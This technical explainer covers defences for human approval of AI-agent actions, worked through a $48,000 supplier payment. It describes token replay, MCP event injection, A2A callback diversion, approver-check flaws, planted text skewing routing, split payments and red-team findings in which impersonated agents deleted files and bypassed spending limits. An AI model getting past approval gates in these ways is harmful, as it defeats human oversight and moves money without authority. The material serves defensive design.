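resume ⇔ (R exists) ∧ (R is unused) ∧ (now < R.expiry) ∧ (R.workflow = this workflow) ∧ (R.step = the step now waiting) ∧ (R.channel = the route the callback used)

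As with message identifiers, the workflow must test these conditions and mark R as used in one indivisible operation.

How random a token needs to be depends on how many workflows are waiting and how many guesses an attacker can make. If N workflows are waiting and each token has b random bits, an attacker who makes G guesses has at most an N × G / 2^b chance of finding a valid token. With 1,000 waiting workflows and 128-bit tokens, an attacker making a billion guesses a second for a year would have about a 1 in 10^19 chance. If the tokens were six-digit numbers instead, about one guess in a thousand would succeed.

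A value can look random and still be predictable. PolicyLayer, a security vendor, describes a 2025 flaw in the software library oatpp-mcp, which used an object's memory address as a session identifier. Computers reuse memory addresses, so an attacker could predict identifiers that the library would later give to other users.

### The token that opened an n8n approval gate

In September 2026, a flaw in n8n showed the risk of not tying a token to one step and one channel. An n8n workflow can pause in several ways, such as by sending a message and waiting for the answer. n8n's chat route lets a user exchange messages with a running workflow. According to the official vulnerability record, reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-86077* (2026), this route accepted a resume token and continued the paused workflow without checking whether the waiting step supported chat messages.

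The record describes an anonymous person who submits a form and receives a resume token. Suppose the supplier gets such a token by submitting the $48,000 invoice through a public form, and the workflow then pauses for the controller. The supplier could use the token on the chat route to move the workflow past the controller's step before the controller decides.

n8n's function for deciding whether a workflow could resume over chat didn't restrict which kinds of step the chat route could resume. Checking only that the token was genuine and belonged to the right run of the workflow would not have helped, because both were true. n8n fixed the flaw in versions 2.37.7 and 2.38.2.

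I would be safer still to give the form submitter and the approver different tokens.

With separate tokens, the submitter's token would only let the browser follow the form. Even a route that failed to check the step would reject that token, because it would not match the approval.

The record gives the flaw a CVSS version 4 score of 6.3, which isn't directly comparable with the version 3 scores in the previous section.

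The same chat route had a simpler flaw in April. GitLab's *CVE-2026-42228* (2026) explains that n8n did not check whether a new connection was authorized to access the workflow run it requested. On a system with a public chat workflow, a stranger who knew a waiting run's execution ID could receive the question meant for the real user and answer it. NVD's *CVE-2026-42228 Detail*, from the US government's vulnerability database, lists the fixed versions as 1.123.32, 2.17.4 and 2.18.1. Identifiers such as execution IDs often appear in logs and web addresses, so knowing one shouldn't be enough to get access to a run.

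A third n8n flaw involved an OAuth token that wasn't tied to one workflow. OAuth is a standard that lets a user give one program limited access to another. The program receives a short-lived access token and a refresh token, which it can use to request new access tokens. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-86073* (2026) reports that n8n tied the first access token to the workflow the user had approved, but not the refresh token. A program approved for one workflow could therefore get access to any other registered workflow that the same user could reach. n8n added the missing check, a comparison with the original grant, in versions 2.37.7 and 2.38.1.

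### Used and expired tokens in Step Functions

AWS Step Functions closes a waiting step when it receives a success or failure report. AWS lists TaskTimedOut as the error for any later call with the same token, so a replayed approval produces an error and doesn't resume anything. For a value that isn't a valid token, AWS lists the error InvalidToken.

The token can deliver only one decision, but it can be used more than once. AWS's *SendTaskHeartbeat* describes a call that a program can make repeatedly with the same token to show that it is still working on the task.

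TaskTimedOut covers both an expired token and a step that has already closed, so the approval application can't distinguish the two from the error alone. If the controller clicks twice, the first click may succeed and the second may produce the error. The application should look up the workflow's state before it reports a failure, because otherwise the controller may ask for the payment again. An error on the controller's first click deserves investigation, because somebody else may have already answered.

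A token lasts as long as its step remains open. AWS's *Troubleshooting issues in Step Functions* recommends a timeout for each task so that workflows don't get stuck. In an approval chain, the timeout also limits how long a leaked token is useful.

To call Step Functions directly, a caller needs both the token and AWS credentials with permission to report task results. If the company encrypts the workflow's data with its own key in AWS's key management service, AWS can also refuse the call when the key's policy or the caller's permissions don't allow it. These limits apply to programs, so the approval application must still check that the logged-in user is the reviewer for whom the workflow issued the token.

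The application's credentials can expire before the resume token does. In *Step functions task token expires after 6.5h*, a question on AWS's support forum, a developer reported that calls began to fail after about six and a half hours, although the task had an eight-hour limit. The error message referred to the security token in the request, which suggests that the machine's temporary AWS credentials had expired, not the task token. An application that waits days for a reviewer has to renew its credentials before it returns the answer.

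### Session hijacking and injected events in MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications, called clients, to servers that offer tools and data. Its advice on hijacking changed in 2026 because the protocol changed.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) covers the protocol's November 25, 2025 version, in which a server could give each client a session ID. It describes two attacks by someone who has stolen or guessed that ID. In one, session impersonation, the server treats the ID as proof of identity and lets the attacker act as the original user.

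Event injection can affect a service in which several copies of a server share a queue. The attacker sends an event to one copy, which puts it in the queue under the victim's session ID. The copy connected to the victim then collects the event and delivers it as an ordinary response. In the payment example, a false report of approval could reach the accounts agent over a connection the agent has good reason to trust. The attack works because the server doesn't check that the sender owns the session before adding the event to the queue.

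The 2025 guidance requires servers that use authorisation to verify every incoming request, and forbids using sessions for authentication. It also recommends storing queued events under both the user ID and the session ID, and taking the user ID from a verified login token. If an attacker guesses a session ID and sends an event, the server stores it under the attacker's own user ID, so the victim's connection won't collect it.

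The official July 28, 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol has no protocol-level sessions. *Key Changes* (2026) also lists the removal of the feature that let a client resume a broken stream and collect missed messages, which earlier guidance had identified as a possible path for injected responses. Servers that need to keep state between requests now use explicit handles, such as a workflow ID. The current security guidance calls the theft of these handles state handle hijacking. Servers must not treat possession of a handle as authentication, and should tie each handle to the authenticated user.

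The new version also changes how a server asks for a person's input. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) sets out the exchange:

1. The client asks the server to use a tool.
2. The server replies that it needs more information. It sends its questions and may add a string called requestState, which holds whatever the server needs to continue.
3. The client obtains the answers and sends the original request again, with the answers and the unchanged string.
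4. The server checks the string and continues.

In the previous version, a server could send a separate notice when a user finished an interaction outside the client, such as on a web page. The 2026 version removes that notice, which leaves attackers one fewer callback to forge. The client now learns the outcome by repeating its request.

The requestState string is a resume token that contains the saved state. The server must assume that an attacker may have changed it. If the string affects authorisation, the server must protect it with HMAC or a similar method and reject it if verification fails. To limit replay, the string should also contain the user's identity, a short expiry time and an identifier for the original request.

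A client can still use the string more than once, so the specification requires the server to enforce single use where it matters. For the $48,000 payment, the server would have to record which strings it had already accepted. The protection also covers only what the server wrote. The client supplies the answer, so a compromised client could report the controller's consent without asking the controller.

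Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* describes an extension for longer jobs. The server gives each job a task ID and gives each question within the job a key that it never reuses for that task. It should ignore answers to questions it never sent, has already received an answer to, or has since replaced. A repeat of the controller's answer then can't count as the treasury officer's, because the two questions have different keys.

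The extension has weaker rules about who may answer. It lets servers use task IDs as bearer tokens as long as outsiders can't guess them. *The MUST that Never Made it into MCP's New Tasks Extension*, by the security firm Mindgard, points out that the published text doesn't require a server to check who is requesting a task. The proposal behind the extension did include that requirement, and Mindgard thinks its omission was probably accidental. Some servers can't identify their callers and must rely on the task ID alone. A payment server can identify its callers, so it should follow MCP's stricter general guidance and check both the task ID and the caller.

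### Callbacks between agents

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent give a task to another and collect the result later. Suppose the accounts agent asks an agent in the treasury department to get the treasury officer's decision. In A2A's terms, the accounts agent is the client and the treasury agent is the server. The accounts agent can register a web address where the treasury agent will send a notice when the task finishes, fails or needs more input. The accounts agent can then wait without keeping a connection open.

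A2A's guide to asynchronous operations gives both sides checks to perform.

| Who checks | What to verify | What the check prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The address is on an approved list, or its owner can answer a challenge | A client directing the server's messages at internal systems or strangers |
| Receiver | The notice carries a valid signature or other credential from the server | An outsider forging a result |
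| Receiver | The notice contains the token that the client registered for this task | A genuine notice being matched to the wrong task |
| Receiver | The notice is recent and its identifier is new | Replay |

The sender must also prove its identity using the method the client specified at registration. After these checks, the client typically fetches the full task from the server.

The task token is optional, and the client chooses its value. The client should generate a new random token for each task. If it uses the same token for every task, it loses most of the benefit because the token no longer shows which task a notice concerns.

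The guide recommends a challenge to confirm who owns an address, but Svix notes that A2A has no standard handshake for this and leaves the design of signatures and retries to whoever builds the server. Servers that support A2A may therefore protect their notifications quite differently.

A client can also set the address after a task has started, which can let an attacker divert notices. Suppose another client of the treasury agent learns the ID of the accounts agent's task and registers its own address for that task. If the server doesn't check whether the task belongs to that client, it will send later notices to the new address. Neither a challenge nor a check of the server's credentials will reveal the problem, because the attacker owns the address and the credentials are valid.

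The consequences depend on what the server sends. A brief notice reveals only the task's ID and its new state, while a fuller one may contain the whole result. If the new address replaces the old one, the accounts agent receives nothing and may wait until it times out. If the treasury agent needs more input, its request goes to the attacker.

The server should therefore accept a change of address only from the client that created the task or from someone authorised by policy. Sending a warning to the old address would also help. The accounts agent can protect itself by fetching the task's state when an expected notice doesn't arrive. A2A already applies a similar ownership rule to listing tasks. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for open agent standards, version 1.0 added a way to list tasks that shows callers only those they are authorised to see.

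An attacker can also change an address before the task begins. A2A agents publish their addresses and abilities in files called agent cards, and the Agentic AI Foundation describes copies of trusted cards in which only the address differs. A client that trusts such a copy sends its task to the impostor, along with the callback address and the task token. The impostor can then return a notice with the right token, so the client needs to verify a signature on the card before sending anything.

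## Checking who is allowed to approve

A callback can come from the correct application and match the correct request, but still report a decision by someone who had no authority to make it. If the accounts clerk, who has a valid login but no authority to approve payments, clicks "approve" on the $48,000 request, the checks on origin and matching will both succeed.

Such mistakes happen when a system fails to check three facts separately. The message is authentic if the approval application sent it and nobody changed it. The person is identified if the application has established which employee clicked. The person is authorised if company policy lets that employee decide this kind of request. A signature can prove authenticity and a login can identify the employee, but the system also needs a list of approvers for each kind of request to check authorisation.

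### The rule for each decision

For a request r and a reply from user u, the server should apply this rule:

accept ⇔ (the server has authenticated u) ∧ (u ∈ Approvers(r.type, r.hop)) ∧ (u ∉ Requesters(r))

Requesters(r) includes the agent that proposed the action and anyone who told it to. Without that condition, a treasury officer could approve a payment that they had told the accounts agent to propose. The server must read the request's type and hop from its own saved record, because a sender could change them in the reply. If the approver list is empty or the server can't load it, nobody may approve.

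Suppose the $48,000 payment has reached the treasury officer's hop, and the company has two treasury officers.

| Who replies | Authenticated? | On the list for this hop? | A requester? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A treasury officer | Yes | Yes | No | Accept |
| The finance controller | Yes | No | No | Refuse |
| The accounts clerk | Yes | No | No | Refuse |
| The other treasury officer, who told the agent to propose the payment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
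| A stranger using a treasury officer's name in a chat | No | Not checked | Not checked | Refuse |

The finance controller is the easiest of these to let through by mistake, because the controller is an approver of this payment, but at the previous hop. A system with a single list of approvers for the whole chain would accept the controller again at this hop.

Some products deliberately let people approve their own requests. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals — advanced*, people can by default approve a request from the chat where it began, although some chat services also require them to be on an approver list. The person who gave the agent its task can therefore often approve what it proposes. This is reasonable for a personal assistant, whose owner may be the only person available to supervise it, but a company paying suppliers needs someone other than the requester to approve.

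### Three flaws in OpenClaw's approver checks

OpenClaw, the open-source agent whose phone-call extension had faulty signature checks, can ask for two kinds of approval. An exec approval allows a command to run on the host computer, and a plugin approval allows an action by an add-on. Reviewers can answer these requests from chat services by typing a command or, in some services, pressing a button. In 2026, the developers fixed three flaws that let unauthorized people answer.

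On Discord, operators could list the people allowed to approve commands, but the typed approval command ignored the list. GCVE's *GHSA-98HH-7GHG-X6RQ* (2026) explains that anyone allowed to send commands to the agent could approve a command waiting to run on the host. Version 2026.3.28 fixed this by making typed approvals check the list. GitLab scores the flaw at 8.8 out of 10.

On the Chinese messaging service QQ, the typed command checked the list of approvers but the approval buttons didn't, so anyone who could see the approval message could press a button and decide the request. GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026) gives this flaw a score of 8 and lists the fix in version 2026.5.18. Corgea's *OpenClaw* advises operators who haven't upgraded to keep the buttons out of conversations that include people who shouldn't approve requests. This works only while the operator controls who joins the conversation.

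The Slack flaw is the clearest real case of the wrong reviewers being able to decide a request. GitLab's *OpenClaw's Slack plugin approvals used the exec approver gate for plugin actions* (2026) describes how the code checked plugin approvals against the list of people allowed to approve commands, so someone the operator had cleared only for commands could also decide plugin approvals. This could happen even when the message was genuine and Slack had identified the sender correctly. In the payment example, the equivalent mistake would be to check the list of controllers while waiting for a treasury officer. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.5.12.

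VulnCheck's *Privilege Escalation in Slack Plugin Approvals via Exec Approver Gate* rates the flaw only 2.3 under CVSS version 4. The attacker must already be an exec approver, and anyone who can approve commands on the host has considerable power. But Corgea's *OpenClaw's Slack plugin approvals used the exec approver gate for plugin actions* notes that the practical impact depends on the operator's configuration. If a company used plugin approvals to restrict payment approval to its treasury department, the same flaw could let an IT administrator release money.

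### Why the check failed in one channel and worked in another

OpenClaw had separate code for checking senders on each chat service, so repairing one check did nothing for the others. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) examined 470 security advisories filed against OpenClaw between January 31 and April 15, 2026. It found that each of 15 adapters, which connect OpenClaw to messaging platforms, had its own sender lists and webhook checks. If all 15 accepted both typed commands and buttons for both kinds of approval, developers would have 60 routes to protect. Leaving the check out of one route wouldn't affect the other 59, and a test by a legitimate approver would succeed with or without the check.

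The order of the steps also matters. GitLab reports that a button press in Telegram could mark its sender as authorised before OpenClaw applied the list of people allowed to send commands.

The remedy is a single check on the server, at the point where it records the decision. Each channel should only collect the answer and pass it on. For the $48,000 payment, the server would handle a reply like this:

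1. The channel sends the server the request's identifier, the reviewer's answer and the permanent ID of the account that gave it.
2. The server verifies that the message came from the channel and finds the employee linked to that account.
3. It loads the saved request and reads its type, current hop and requesters.
4. It looks up the approvers for that type and hop, and refuses the answer if the employee isn't among them or is one of the requesters.
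5. It records the decision and the employee's identity together, and refuses later answers to the same question.

A developer could then add a new button without writing a new approval rule. The tests should still try every route, using an employee who can approve some requests but not the one in the test. Testing with an employee who has no approval rights would not have exposed the Slack flaw.

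The server must check the permissions of the person who answered, not those of the program that delivered the answer. OpenClaw checked the delivering program instead, a flaw published in February 2026. GitLab's *OpenClaw authorization bypass* (2026) explains that OpenClaw correctly required a special permission from any program that called the approval function directly. But a program without that permission could send the approval command as a chat message, and the chat code, a confused deputy like the compiler at Tymshare, would call the same function with its own, greater privileges.

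OpenClaw now handles more of this work centrally. OpenClaw's *Channel approvals* tells developers to send new button answers to a common approval service and to state the kind of approval explicitly rather than guess it from an identifier. If two people answer through different channels, the service returns the decision it recorded first. In Google Chat, the buttons carry only a meaningless token, and the server looks up the request and the decision in its own records, so altering the token could not turn a command approval into a plugin approval. But some of the code for authorising reviewers still belongs to individual channels, and a mistake in one of them could let the wrong person approve a request.

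The rules also vary between channels. Discord and Telegram accept approvals only from people on the approver list, while by default anyone who may send commands in a generic chat can approve. A company that moved its approvals from Discord to a generic chat could widen the group of approvers without meaning to. OpenClaw's *Matrix rich messages and approvals* describes a separate list for exec approvals on Matrix, an open chat network, but plugin approvals use the list of people who may send the agent direct messages. Adding a colleague to that list so they can ask the agent questions also lets them approve plugin actions. For payments, permission to talk to the agent and permission to approve should always be separate.

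### Names, email replies and emailed codes

A correct approver list is useless if the server can't verify who is replying. Chat and email provide several kinds of evidence of the sender's identity, but most of them are weak.

| Evidence | What it shows | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Display name | What the account holder chose to be called | Anyone may be able to choose the same name |
| Permanent account ID | Which chat account sent the reply | Someone may have taken over the account |
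| Email reply | At best, which mailbox sent it | Assistants or agents may use the same mailbox |
| Emailed code | Somebody could read the mailbox | That person or program may not be the approver |
| Passkey on a separate device | Somebody used a registered device | A thief may have unlocked it, or someone may have registered the wrong device |

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* finds that relying on changeable sender details, such as names, is a recurring cause of faults in the messaging adapters. Names can cause trouble even when nobody changes them. GitLab's *OpenClaw has a Discord `allowFrom` slug-collision authorization bypass* (2026) describes how OpenClaw simplified Discord names before comparing them with a list of permitted users. This could make two different names identical, allowing the wrong user to match an entry. Comparing permanent account IDs avoids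 this problem.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when a language model has to decide who somebody is. In a laboratory test, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make OpenClaw agents fail. The agents had Discord and email accounts, long-term memory and the ability to run commands.

In one case, a researcher adopted the display name of an agent's owner. In the channel where the researcher and the agent had already been talking, the agent noticed that the account ID was not the owner's and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, the agent had no record of that conversation and relied on the display name and the tone of the messages to identify the sender. It accepted the researcher as its owner, deleted its memory and configuration files, and reassigned administrative access. A researcher later impersonated the owner in the same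 way and got the agent to email a false accusation to its contacts.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites two more cases from the same study. In one, an agent asked for confirmation twice before a destructive reset, and both times the answer came from the requester, who was not the owner. The rule against requesters approving their own requests would have stopped this. In the other, two agents correctly distrusted a suspicious email, but then tried to verify their owner by asking a Discord account that might itself have been compromised, so its reply would have added no evidence.

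Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent Discord ID in the agent's instructions. They say this would be only a partial remedy, and harder to apply across services that lack stable identities. It would also leave the language model to compare the IDs. The study collected individual failures and did not measure how often they happen. The impersonated owner's agent ran on Kimi K2.5, which newer models have since overtaken. A stronger model might have checked the ID in both channels, but a $48,000 payment shouldn't depend on the model doing so when ordinary code could compare the ID every time.

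Email has similar problems. An attacker may be able to forge the sender's name and address. Mail systems can verify which domain sent a message, but not which person wrote it. An agent that can send mail from the controller's account can produce a reply that passes all these checks, and one that can read the inbox can use any approval code sent there. *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (PYMNTS, November 2026) reported that nine of ten AI models had bypassed spending limits when they could read approval codes in a user's email, but the researchers' paper, *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026), gives the number as seven.

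### Approval on a channel the agent can't reach

Kodathala and colleagues propose testing an approval channel by asking whether someone who had taken over the agent could produce the approval. A "yes" in the agent's own chat fails this test because the agent can reach that channel. A secret stored on the computer where the agent runs also fails, even if it belongs to a separate security program. Separately, they require the approval to cover exactly the action that runs.

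Breckenridge and colleagues prove a similar result mathematically. If a person can reach an online service only through a computer that the agent controls, no protocol can guarantee that the service accepts only what the person approved. Roughly, the agent can intercept whatever the person sends and use it for a different request. That guarantee requires something the agent doesn't control, such as a separate phone.

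A separate phone helps only if the service can verify that the signing key came from that trusted device. Otherwise, the agent could register its own key. Breckenridge and colleagues find that common authenticator apps and hardware wallets, small devices that hold cryptographic keys, generally don't meet their requirements. Their prototype, Countersign, uses the phone makers' systems for certifying keys. Its central logic takes about 1,000 lines of code on the server and 150 in each app, so programming may be one of the smaller costs.

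Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) is a standard way to ask for a decision on a separate device. The program that needs permission contacts an authorisation server directly, and the server contacts the user. Auth0's *Secure “Human in the Loop” Interactions for AI Agents*, from a company that sells login software, describes this sequence for agents. Applied to the treasury officer's hop, it would work as follows:

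1. The workflow selects the treasury officer under the routing policy and asks the authorisation server for approval of the $48,000 payment.
2. The server sends a notification to the officer's phone.
3. The officer logs in on the phone, reads the request and approves or rejects it.
4. The server reports the outcome to the workflow. If the officer approved, it also issues an access token for the payment.
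5. The executor checks the approval and uses the token to pay.

In Auth0's version, the agent both requests approval and carries out the action. Auth0 writes that even a compromised agent can't perform a sensitive action without explicit approval, but this is true only if the agent has no other credentials that allow the action. The claim is much more likely to hold if only the executor has those credentials.

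Auth0 lists push notifications, email and text messages as ways to reach the user. Email is acceptable for notifying the officer that a request is waiting, but the decision should require a login that the agent can't complete. A link that approves the payment when anyone opens it would have the same weakness as emailed codes. CIBA also doesn't establish that the person who answered is a treasury officer. The requesting program specifies whom the server should ask, so the workflow still has to apply the approver rule to the answer.

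The officer can log in with a passkey, which uses a public-key signature made with a private key held on the officer's phone. The service sends a fresh challenge, the officer unlocks the phone with a fingerprint or PIN, and the phone signs the challenge. The signature works only for that service, and earlier signatures don't help anyone produce a new one. There is also no code for an agent to find in an inbox. But the phone doesn't display the challenge it signs, so the officer still relies on the approval page for correct payment details.

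The arrangement requires each approver to have a registered device and a way to replace it if it breaks or is lost. Registration is a weak point, since Kodathala and colleagues describe an attack in which an agent registers its own passkey for a user who doesn't have one yet. Replacement can be another if the help desk will register a new phone based only on an email, because an attacker who controls the approver's mailbox can then get around the passkey. And when the authorisation server is down or the officer's phone has no signal, the payment has to wait.

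A second device may also add little in ordinary cases. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, approval on a phone showed no measurable advantage over a trusted confirmation screen on the agent's own computer. The phone matters if an attacker takes over that whole computer, because the attacker would then control the confirmation screen too. A company might reasonably accept that risk for a $480 order of printer paper.

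A separate channel also can't stop an agent from asking repeatedly until a tired reviewer gives in. Kodathala and colleagues found that this succeeded 45 to 60 percent of the time against their own phone-based system, but they used a simulated approver, so the result doesn't show how often real people would give in. None of the seven agent frameworks in which the researchers could measure this limited the number of requests within a run, and in five of them a single turn by the model could create 20 pending approvals. They recommend capping pending requests, merging duplicates and locking out an agent after repeated refusals.

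## Choosing the reviewer and keeping extra steps out

A list of approvers for each hop protects a payment only if the request goes through the right hops. If a chain sends the $48,000 request to the finance controller alone, the controller's reply can pass every check on its origin, author and match to the request, and the treasury officer will never know about the payment.

### Routing as a function

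The choice of hops works like a function. Facts about the request and a version of the policy go in, and an ordered list of required approvals comes out:

Required = Route(facts, policy version)

Suppose the company also lets the controller approve payments of $10,000 or less alone. Version 7 of its policy then gives:

Route(supplier payment of $48,000, version 7) = (finance controller, treasury officer)

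Route(supplier payment of $9,600, version 7) = (finance controller)

The function can be correct and still choose the wrong reviewers if its inputs are wrong. Anyone who controls one of those inputs can influence who reviews the request.

| Input | Who might control it | Effect on the review | Safer source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | The agent that fills in the request | A figure below $10,000 removes the treasury officer | The payment the executor will actually send |
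| Category | The supplier, through the wording of the invoice | The payment moves to a category with fewer approvals | The company's supplier and bank records |
| Risk label | A language model that has read the invoice | A "low" label can skip a review | Fixed rules |
| Named approver | The agent, or anyone who can edit the staff directory | The request goes to a careless or friendly reviewer | The approver list in the policy |
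| Urgency | Anyone who can write "urgent" | The request takes an emergency route with fewer approvals | An incident record the requester can't create |

Ordinary processing can also send a case to the wrong reviewer, with no attacker involved. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi et al., 2026) gives the example of an insurer whose policy is to escalate any application with three or more material exceptions. Software finds four exceptions in one application. One step treats two mismatched addresses as the same property, which leaves three. Another treats an earlier loss as a duplicate, which leaves two, and a third dismisses a discrepancy in floor area as too small to matter. Only one exception remains when the application reaches the router, so the router does not escalate it. Each step stayed within its authority, but their combined effect was to determine whether the application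 was escalated, which was the router's job.

Kurady and colleagues recommend that the router recount from the original records, using the policy's own definitions. This works only if earlier steps keep what they set aside, for example by marking an exception as resolved instead of deleting it. The recount is also less reliable when it depends on judgement, such as whether an exception is "material", because a second language model may make the same judgement as the first.

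### Four ways to divert the $48,000 payment

In each of these diversions, the payment avoids the treasury officer.

| Diversion | What reaches the router | Who reviews | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed category | A $48,000 transfer between the company's own accounts | The controller | Read the facts from the system of record |
| Split payment | Five supplier payments of $9,600 | The controller, five times | Add up payments over a time window |
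| Added hop | A "treasury pre-check" already marked as approved | The controller and an automated checker | Never let an added hop replace a required one |
| Timeout | A request the treasury officer hasn't answered | The controller and an operations manager | Block the payment when time runs out |

In the first diversion, the controller alone may approve transfers between the company's own bank accounts. If the accounts agent labels the supplier's payment as an internal transfer, by mistake or because of planted text, the payment no longer goes to the treasury officer. The router should therefore ignore the label, take the destination account from the payment itself, and look up its owner in the system of record, the database that the company treats as authoritative. A payment to an account that isn't in the database should take the strictest route. The agent also must not be able to edit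 the database, or it could register the supplier's account as one of the company's own.

A fact can also change after the router has used it. In another of Kurady and colleagues' examples, an insurer refers any account with more than $250,000 of losses in five years to a manager. The first document shows $210,000, so the account takes the automatic route. A second document adds $75,000, but the system doesn't repeat the check, and the insurer issues a quote despite $285,000 of losses. A payment request that starts at $9,600 and later grows to $48,000 could miss a required review in the same way. The router has to run again whenever one of its inputs changes.

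### Splitting a payment below the threshold

Five payments of $9,600 add up to $48,000, and each is small enough for the controller to approve alone. When Kodathala and colleagues tested this kind of splitting, it succeeded every time without a limit on totals and never with one. Their default limit requires a new approval once a user's actions reach five, or $200, within ten minutes. A ten-minute window would miss one $9,600 payment a day, so the accounts department needs a much longer one. With a 30-day window, the router would compare this figure with the $10,000 threshold:

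total = paid to this supplier in the last 30 days + waiting for approval or payment + this request

If the company has paid the supplier nothing else that month, the first $9,600 payment needs only the controller's approval. The second brings the total to $19,200 and also needs the treasury officer's approval, so one small payment can get through each month on the controller's approval alone. The router can prevent this by also checking the invoice, because all five payments refer to the same $48,000 invoice.

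The total has to include waiting payments. If it counts only completed ones, the router will check each of five simultaneous requests without counting the other four. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for AI agents, counts outstanding reservations in its rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals. The router must also calculate the total and reserve the new amount in one indivisible step, or it could approve two requests against the same total. Saha (2026) argues that an ordinary permission can't take account of running budgets and reservations, and proposes a separate protocol for these decisions. Kodathala and colleagues found that in the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's standard for purchases by agents, a budget limits total spending only if the developer stores past spending and adds it up.

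Totals create extra work for reviewers. A supplier that earns $4,000 a week crosses the threshold with its third payment, even though nobody has split a payment. The company could set a higher monthly limit for suppliers under contract, with treasury approving the limit in advance. Totals also depend on knowing who the supplier is. One owner with two company names gets two totals, and Kurady and colleagues point out that keeping more records can't correct a total that covers the wrong entity. Grouping payments by bank account as well as by name makes it harder to split payments between companies, but an owner can open several accounts.

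Even when a total sends a request to the right reviewer, they can miss the problem if the screen shows only the latest $9,600. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests that look harmless until the reviewer knows what came before. Eighty unpaid volunteers made 960 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions.

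| What the reviewer's screen showed | Unsafe requests approved |
|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% |
| The same facts, with the combined effect in one statement | 24.2% |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last drop in unsafe approvals is less certain, because the interval for the difference included zero after statistical adjustment. Even with the best display, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. For the split payments, the treasury officer's screen should at least show that the payment is the second of five on one $48,000 invoice.

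### Added hops and expired deadlines

Extra hops are often legitimate. A company may want its lawyers to look at a new supplier, or a program to compare the invoice with the purchase order. Extra hops become dangerous when the workflow counts approvals without checking which hops they came from. For example, if a component adds an automated "treasury pre-check" after the controller's hop, a workflow that requires two approvals would count the controller's and the pre-check's as enough.

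A workflow can prevent this by letting an added hop delay or reject a request but never counting its approval towards the required ones. The required approvals must all appear in the right order, though others may come between them. If the policy requires the controller and then the treasury officer, the list (controller, pre-check, treasury officer) passes, but (controller, pre-check) fails because the treasury officer's approval is missing. The workflow should recognise each hop by an identifier that the policy assigns, because any component could call its own step "treasury review". Only people who may change the policy should be able to add hops, since even a hop whose approval doesn't count can hold up a payment or expose its details.

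The last diversion uses a delay instead of an extra hop. The treasury officer is on leave, and after 24 hours an escalation rule passes the request to an operations manager who has no authority over payments. Because the routing now depends on time, the requester can influence who reviews the request by choosing when to send it. Someone who can delete or misdirect the officer's notification can also influence who reviews it.

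The safe rule is to let a request expire unpaid when the deadline passes. A request can still be escalated to another reviewer on the approver list for the same hop, such as the other treasury officer. It can't go to a more senior manager outside treasury, because seniority doesn't give someone the authority that the policy requires. Some legitimate payments will be late under this rule. A company can reduce the delays by naming enough treasury officers in advance, which is better than choosing stand-ins when a payment is already overdue.

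### When two rules match the same payment

A request may match several rules. *AESP* lets an action go ahead if any one of the agent's active policies permits it, and suggests keeping an everyday policy and an emergency policy with different thresholds. If the everyday policy allows payments up to $10,000 and the emergency policy allows up to $50,000, the $48,000 payment fails the first but passes the second, and no person reviews it. The protocol requires a person to authorise any change that gives an agent broader permissions, so someone would have agreed to the emergency policy, but they might not have expected it to cover an ordinary invoice.

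An approval chain should require all the approvals specified by every matching rule, so that a lenient rule can't cancel a strict one. Anyone who wants an exception then has to write it into the strict rule, where a policy reviewer is more likely to notice it.

### Setting the risk level with fixed rules

Many chains route requests by risk level, which some component has to assign. AWS advises combining fixed properties of the action, such as its type and target, with signals such as frequency, time of day and recent anomalies. It advises leaving the final decision to fixed rules because planted text can sway a language model. A sentence in an invoice describing a $48,000 payment as routine has no effect on a rule that compares the amount with a $10,000 threshold.

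*RerouteGuard* (2026) tested four learned routers that choose which language model should answer a question, and found that crafted text changed their choices more than 80 percent of the time on average. Those routers judge how hard a question is, so the figure isn't an estimate for approval chains, but both have the weakness of choosing a route from text that the sender wrote. The study's filter caught nearly all the attacks, with false alarms on fewer than 4 percent of normal questions, but the filter is another model that an attacker can probe. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) recommends removing the message text from the decision and relying on the application's own instructions and on validated data, such as the account type.

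AWS does allow a model's opinion as an optional input that fixed rules check again. A simple way to do this is to let the model raise the risk level but never lower it:

risk level = the higher of (level from the rules, level from the model)

At worst, planted text can then suppress the model's warning, but the approvals required by the rules remain. The model can still waste reviewers' time by raising too many alarms. *ClawSentry* (2026), a security monitor for agents, limits exposure by using fixed rules to settle the clear cases first. The model reads attacker-influenced text only in the remaining cases, and it cannot act on the computer it protects. Similarly, in Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, model judges may supply facts, but a policy decides whether to allow, warn, deny or escalate.

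Fixed rules don't help if the agent supplies their inputs, such as the amount.

### Code-owner reviews on GitHub

Software projects have used automatic routing of this kind for years. GitHub's *Introducing code owners* (2017) announced the CODEOWNERS file, which lists who is responsible for which parts of a project. When someone proposes a change, GitHub asks the owners of the affected files to review it. A project can also require an owner's approval before anyone merges the change.

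A proposed change sits on its own branch, a separate copy of the project, until someone merges it into the target branch. GitHub's *About code owners* explains that GitHub reads the list of code owners from the target branch, so a programmer who removes an owner from the list in the proposed change doesn't affect who reviews that change. In the routing function, the changed files are the facts and the list on the target branch is the policy version.

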